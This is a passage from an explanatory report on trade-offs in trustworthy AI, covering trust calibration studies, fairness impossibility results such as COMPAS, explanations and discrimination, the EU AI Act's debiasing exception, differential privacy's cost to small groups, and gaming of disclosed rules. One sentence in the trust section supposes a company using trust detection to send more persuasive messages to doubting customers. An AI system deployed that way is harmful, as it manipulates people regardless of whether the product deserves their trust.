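When trust was below 5, the AI instead gave reasons in favour of its answer. In those moments, the total of overreliance and underreliance fell by 9% to 38%. The widely quoted "up to 38%" is therefore the best result among three tasks, and it applies only to people who distrusted the AI. It came from a task in which people answered science questions with help from an AI whose confidence scores were higher than its accuracy justified.

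Adjusting the message to the person's trust generally worked better than giving everyone the same message. When the message always supported the AI's answer, the doctors' accuracy fell. Results were also encouraging in a smaller test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, where overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among people with high trust, and underreliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among people with low trust.

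These systems relied on people reporting their trust after every question, which few would put up with at work. When the researchers tried to predict trust from the course of the interaction instead, their best method's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 with what people reported. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which is rarely possible in medicine or lending. A company could also misuse the technique by detecting a customer's doubts and sending more persuasive messages, whether or not its product deserved trust.

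### Can ratings help people choose a better system?

Erlei and colleagues tested whether published information helps people avoid a bad AI before they start using it. For each skin image, loan application or hotel review, the 330 participants could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned money for each correct decision.

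Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy rating from earlier tests. Every good system had a high rating, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a real product may do well on a benchmark and badly in practice. The value of the rating depended on how many bad systems were on offer:

| Bad systems out of ten | Highly rated systems that were good | Extra correct decisions out of ten with ratings |
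|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 (not significant) |

The ratings did not change how often people used AI, but they led people to choose better systems. In the worst market, even a highly rated system would have been right only about 34% of the time on average (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 15%), so people would have done better to decide for themselves. Nobody told them how many of the systems were bad, and without fuller information they still let AI make about a third of their decisions.

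Another 30 participants in the worst market also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They made about three more correct decisions out of ten than people with no information. Yet they used AI for only 57.7% of decisions, and this reluctance lowered their scores by an average of nearly five correct answers out of 30. They may have overrated their own judgment or preferred to stay in control.

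Real buyers would probably gain less from ratings. A system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong is far worse than a coin toss, so avoiding it brings an unusually large gain. The ratings were also honest, whereas real sellers can choose which test results to advertise. Mandatory, standardised ratings would limit that choice, but only if the tests resembled the work buyers need done.

### When distrust may be justified

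People who apply for welfare benefits usually can't choose which system assesses them. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. In the two surveys that offered a public servant as the alternative, benefit recipients were about six points less willing than other people, on a 100-point scale, to let AI decide.

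The researchers told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to let AI decide (p = 0.21). However, the Max Planck Society's press release, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the right of appeal slightly increased trust.

Welfare recipients have good reasons to be cautious about AI, though an agency might see their caution as a communication problem. Welfare systems that use AI have wrongly denied people benefits and accused them of fraud, and Amsterdam's careful attempt to build a fair one failed in its pilot. A successful appeal may restore the money, but only after the claimant has gone without it. In a third survey, recipients cared about wrongful rejections almost as much as other people did, but gave only about half as much weight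 to speed, the main benefit on offer.

Some of the distrust may still be excessive. British participants slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, though they may have doubted that it would perform as described. None of the surveys included an AI that made fewer wrongful rejections than public servants, so they can't show whether recipients would accept one.

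People who don't receive benefits overestimated recipients' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American survey and by 4.2 points in the British one, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A government that consults only the general public could therefore overestimate support for its system among the people the system will assess.

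## Where do these measures work against each other?

The sharpest conflict is between fairness measures. When two groups differ in how often they have the trait a system predicts, no imperfect system can treat them equally by every common measure of fairness. Privacy protection can make a system less accurate for small groups, and explanations can help people cheat, but better design can reduce both problems. Some conflicts persist because people disagree about what matters more.

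### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one did reoffend.

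Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose ratings are equally reliable for both must make errors at different rates. She used records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended within two years. The conflict follows from a formula that holds for any system that gives yes-or-no answers:

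FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that has the trait.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the trait.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags.

Suppose a welfare office uses a system to find serious errors in applications, and its PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 300 applications contain errors, and the system flags 180 of them. Those 180 must make up 60% of all its flags in the group, so it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly. The same steps give the figures for group B:

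| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| People with errors | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 40 |
| People without errors | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

The office can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up one of the other equalities. To lower group A's rate to 4.4% while keeping flags equally reliable in both groups, the system would have to catch only 16% of the errors in group A, compared with 60% in group B. To raise group B's rate to 17.1% while still catching 60% of its errors, the system would have to flag 154 blameless people instead of 40, and only 28% of the group's flags would be correct.

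With the base rates in Broward County, equal PPV and TPR would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white ones. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend. A gap like this can therefore arise even if a tool never uses race. That doesn't make it harmless. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence, and showed that the average difference in punishment between the innocent members of two groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time were 12 months and the rates were those in the table, the difference would be about a month and a half:

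12 × (0.171 − 0.044) = 1.5

The base rates may also be wrong. Researchers usually have to count rearrests instead of crimes, so if the police arrest members of one group more readily, that group's recorded rate will be too high.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give probabilities. It considers three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the trait. The second is that people with the trait have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without it do too. A system can meet all three conditions only if the trait is equally common in both groups or the system predicts perfectly. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software with a judge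 would not avoid the problem.

### Is nearly equal good enough?

An office may not need exact equality between groups. Practitioners are often comfortable with small differences, according to *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023). If false positive rates, true positive rates and PPV can each differ by up to five percentage points, many combinations satisfy all three limits, even when base rates differ by nearly 20 points. More accurate systems can meet the limits in more ways.

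Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for selections of people that would be roughly fair on all three measures. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found one no matter how many people the system had to select. For a German exam in Ukraine, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban ones had the outcome being predicted, they found none. These results may be too optimistic because the search used everyone's actual outcome. A model that has to predict outcomes may not find a fair selection even when one exists.

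A limit in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. If the welfare office raised its PPV to 0.8 and kept its TPR at 0.6, the false positive rates would fall to 6.4% and 1.7%. These are within five points of each other, but a blameless person in group A would still be nearly four times as likely to be investigated. That ratio is the same for any imperfect system whose PPV and TPR are the same for both groups, because it then depends only on the base rates. Better accuracy still helps, since far fewer blameless people in either group would be investigated.

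*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a minimum for the unfairness that remains when a system's average scores are equal across groups, both for people with the trait and for people without it. If the trait is 20 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, and the scores are off by an average of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system must overstate one group's risk relative to the other's by at least six percentage points (0.2 × 0.3).

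Another approach is to apply one fairness measure to the scores and another to the final decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates. This is useful if officials see only the scores and care about equal errors, but the formula still applies to the decisions, so a flag will be less reliable in the group with the lower base rate.

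Researchers also disagree about how much a fairness correction reduces accuracy. Bell and colleagues describe research on four public policy problems in which equalising missed cases across groups barely lowered positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are correct. But *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) found that, for pretrial release in Broward County, the trade-off between fairness constraints and public safety could be large. The size of the trade-off appears to depend on the fairness measure and the setting.

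No design can remove the conflict between exact measures, which has appeared in deployed systems including COMPAS and Amsterdam's Smart Check. Choosing between the measures is a value judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering how each type of error affects people. If a medical test only leads to further checks, missed cases may matter most, so equal false negative rates are a sensible aim. If a flag can put someone in jail, there is a stronger case for equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs calibrated scores.

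### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

People often recommend explanations as a way to expose discrimination. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles and groups their claims about these benefits into seven types. It found that the claims were often vague, lacked an ethical basis or didn't match what the explanation methods could do. It calls for such claims to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method improves it, and who benefits. For example, an attribution that helps a bank's auditor find a biased feature may do nothing for applicants the bank has already refused.

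The survey assessed arguments and did not pool experimental results, so it doesn't rule out that explanations sometimes make decisions fairer. But explanations can make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that explanations produced afterwards, without access to a model's workings, cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

The lending experiment described earlier also tested how people respond when they do see an explanation. Participants had to allocate loans between two borrowers, one rated low risk by the AI and the other high risk. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that participants were more likely to overrule the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that it had penalised women or non-White borrowers. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, they became 7.4 percentage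 points, or 40.6%, more likely to move to an equal allocation. Those figures imply a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most participants did not choose an equal allocation even after learning that race and gender had affected the rating.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk ratings for borrowers, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1 only if the borrower repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the rating but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. That 8.8-point difference nearly disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, which suggests that people were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

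Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. When participants could penalise people who had a repayment bonus and had followed a biased recommendation, they imposed 51% heavier penalties on those who had chosen not to see the explanation.

A second experiment found that people also undervalue explanations when discrimination isn't involved. An AI rated a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more useful, because it could show whether the AI had misread the gap, but the amount participants would pay for one fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after a short tutorial on how to combine the two pieces of information.

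In the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people online for the main experiment. The participants were not bankers, and their bonuses were tiny. A professional would have more money at stake but also more to fear from a discrimination lawsuit, so the experiment doesn't show how often bank staff avoid explanations.

This conflict is mainly a drawback that design can reduce. A bank could display explanations automatically and change what it rewards. Checking an AI more carefully need not reduce accuracy either. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. The experiment didn't test explanations, so a bank would have to test whether combining them with this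 encouragement works better.

### Finding bias requires sensitive data

To check whether a model wrongly flags more people of one ethnicity, an office has to know or estimate people's ethnicity. The GDPR forbids organisations to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health unless an exception applies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that correcting bias by changing the training data may conflict with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Reweighting the records might be easier to defend because it leaves their contents unchanged.

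The AI Act's exception for bias checks originally covered only the providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Union justified the wider exception partly by citing scoring tools for public permits, which may not count as high-risk but can still shut some groups out of services.

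*Art. 4a AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The organisation has to secure the data, limit its reuse, record why it needed it, and delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also can't let other parties access the data. Read literally, this could stop a company from giving the records to an independent auditor, although the company could run the auditor's tests itself and return the totals. For organisations newly covered by the exception, the article allows bias checks but doesn't require them.

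IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, which discusses the earlier exception, sets out the arguments for and against. Without an exception, organisations struggle to find and correct discrimination. But storing sensitive data creates a risk of leaks and abuse, and having the data doesn't guarantee that organisations can build a fair system. Someone who has faced ethnic discrimination may reasonably want a benefits office to check its model for bias but not to keep a list of claimants' ethnicities.

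Meta's housing ads show that protecting data about users' race can make fairness checks less precise. In Guidehouse's test, the random noise that hides users' estimated race made far fewer ads appear to meet the stricter fairness limit. This conflict exists in a deployed system. Better methods can reduce it, but how much privacy to give up for a more precise check is still a choice of values.

### Privacy noise can cost small groups more

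Noise can also change how well a model works. An AI model may retain details of the people in its training data, and attackers can sometimes extract them. Differential privacy limits this risk by limiting how much any one person's record can affect the result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here P is a probability, ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With a smaller ε, the result reveals less about whether a person's record was in the data.

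Engineers usually make a neural network's training private by changing how it learns from each example. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each example, which shows how to adjust the model to reduce its error. Private training limits the size of each gradient (called clipping) and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise tends to average out over many examples, so the model still learns patterns that appear in thousands of them, but it is more likely to miss rare ones.

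Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this with images of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone:

| Training method | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Differential privacy | 77% | 98% |

Privacy protection lowered accuracy by 20 points on the rare digit, 8, and by one point on the common one. A typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each of them. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient for 8s started at about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping gradients to a limit of 1 would shrink a gradient of 12 to a twelfth and a gradient of 3 to a third. With clipping but no noise, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so clipping alone did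 not account for the drop.

The same researchers found that private training reduced a gender classifier's accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones. It also reduced accuracy more on tweets in African-American English than on those in standard American English. The researchers deliberately made one group scarce in these laboratory tests, so the results show that the harm can occur but not how common it is in products.

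Differential privacy doesn't always reduce accuracy more for the smaller group. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found exceptions in two standard datasets. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) helps explain why. Its mathematical analysis identifies two causes of accuracy loss besides a group's share of the data: how strongly the group's distinguishing features show up and how severely clipping affects the group, so a small group with simple, distinctive features may do well.

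Engineers can narrow the accuracy gap between groups, but this sometimes lowers overall accuracy. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) narrowed the gap at the same level of privacy by changing how often training sampled from each group, but overall accuracy on a dataset of celebrity faces was about eight points lower. *SoK* (2023), a survey of conflicts between fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that PATE, a different private training method, also harms small groups less.

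Small groups may not be better off without the privacy protection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite research in which attacks that exploit leaked training data affect underrepresented groups most. Privacy protection may therefore reduce accuracy most for the people who most need the protection.

### Explanations can reveal other people's data

Some explanations reveal training data directly. A hospital system might justify a diagnosis by showing a similar past patient, using the approach described earlier that helped a small group of clinicians. If that patient was 94 and had a rare disease, removing the name might not hide their identity. The hospital could show an invented case or one that combines several patients, but that would represent the model's training data less faithfully.

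Other explanations can leak information indirectly. A model may respond differently to a record it was trained on than to a new one, and a detailed attribution gives an attacker more numbers for detecting that difference than a yes-or-no answer does. Hospitals and banks can reduce this risk by reporting fewer decimal places, limiting repeated requests, or training the model with differential privacy. Each of these makes the explanation or the model somewhat less precise, so design can reduce the conflict between explainability and privacy but may not remove it.

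### When does revealing a rule invite cheating?

An explanation that tells people how to get a better result can also help them cheat. In the simple bank example from earlier, an applicant with $30,000 of debt was two points over the limit. Paying off $10,000 would lower their score by two points and probably make the new loan easier to repay. The score would also fall by two points if a relative took over $10,000 of the debt for a week while they applied for the loan, even if they then took the debt back.

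Whether disclosure leads to improvement or manipulation depends partly on which is easier. If applicants can pay a relative $50 to help them lower their debt for a week, while paying it off takes four years, many will be tempted to do the former. If the bank looks at average debt over the past year, this manipulation becomes much harder and real repayment becomes relatively more attractive.

The rule also has to reward something that affects the outcome. Paying off debt frees up money for repayments, but honestly staying at the same address for longer may raise a score just as much without making the applicant better able to repay. Banks can use features like time at an address to predict repayment only as long as people don't change them to raise their scores.

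Cheating can hurt honest applicants too. Suppose 5% of 900 people with low debt default, compared with 20% of people with high debt. If 100 people with high debt hide it and join the first group, the default rate among people who appear to have low debt rises from 5% to 6.5%:

(45 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.065

The bank may respond by charging everyone more or refusing people it would have accepted before. Applicants with rich relatives or good advisers will also find it easier to cheat, so revealing a rule can make lending less fair. But if the 100 people really pay off their debts and become as reliable as the others, the rate stays at 5% and 100 more people can borrow safely.

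A bank could make its credit score harder to game by revealing less about it. American lenders, for example, can give "length of residence" as a reason for denying credit without saying how long would be enough. But this also gives honest applicants less help. Secrecy is easier to justify for a fraud check, because honest claimants have nothing to improve and a precise threshold mostly helps people who want to stay below it. Claimants still need enough information to correct mistakes, and a court or regulator can inspect the full rule in private.

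Knowing how a live system works changes what people do. In the field experiment with student loan borrowers, messages about their credit scores led to fewer late payments, which is a real improvement. The Compass browser extension instead manipulated YouTube's recommendations by watching and liking videos in a background tab. It did this to serve the person whose feed it was, so gaming is not always a harm. Neither experiment measured whether a detailed explanation of a refusal leads to more cheating or more improvement.

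A public rule might even ease the conflict between fairness measures. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a system can have equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups if people change their behaviour in response to its rule, even when changing is harder for some groups than others. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect system can do this only if the groups end up with the same base rate. The result is theoretical and would fail in practice if people faked the change.

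Designers can therefore usually reduce gaming by using information that is hard to fake and that affects the outcome. If no such information exists, the organisation has to choose between helping honest people more and making cheating harder.

### Which wish should a control obey?

A control that responds to a user's latest behaviour can undo what the same user asked for earlier. On TikTok, for example, rejected topics returned to accounts that watched them again. A single viewing isn't enough to establish whether the user still wants to avoid the topic.

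Suppose 1,000 people block betting videos, and a month later each watches one that a friend sent. Betting no longer worries 700 of them, but the other 300 are still trying to stop gambling. Bringing betting videos back risks a relapse among the 300, while keeping the block frustrates the 700, who have to change a setting. Better predictions could reduce these errors, but someone still has to decide how many users it is worth frustrating to prevent one relapse. It is probably worth frustrating many users to prevent a gambling relapse, but hardly any to spare someone the cooking videos they had blocked.

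Apps could avoid much of the guesswork by asking people how long a block should last and whether watching a video should lift it. They could also wait a day before removing a block on gambling content. The delay favors the person's earlier wish, which is not always the wiser one. Someone who panics and blocks news about an illness may need it later, so people should eventually be able to reverse even a firm choice.

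Optional controls also shift responsibility from the company to the user. A platform can point to its safety tools when someone comes to harm, even if hardly anyone uses them. Users may accept the blame too, as they did in *The Illusion of Control*.

The case for respecting people's choices is still strong. Adults know things about their own lives that a platform doesn't, and they can reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking. A company that chooses for them may put its revenue first, and a government may restrict material just because it dislikes it. A setting that reduces one harm can increase another, as the chronological feed did in the 2020 election experiment. When no option is safer in every respect, users have a good claim to decide which harm they would rather avoid.

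This argument is weaker for young children, and for people who have asked for help because they can't control their use. It also doesn't cover harm to others. Accepting the risk of being fooled by a fake video doesn't entitle someone to spread the video.

One compromise is a protective default that adults can switch off. It addresses low uptake and preserves choice, but the company still isn't neutral. If most people leave the default alone, as TikTok's users did with its daily reminder, whoever sets it is in effect deciding for them.
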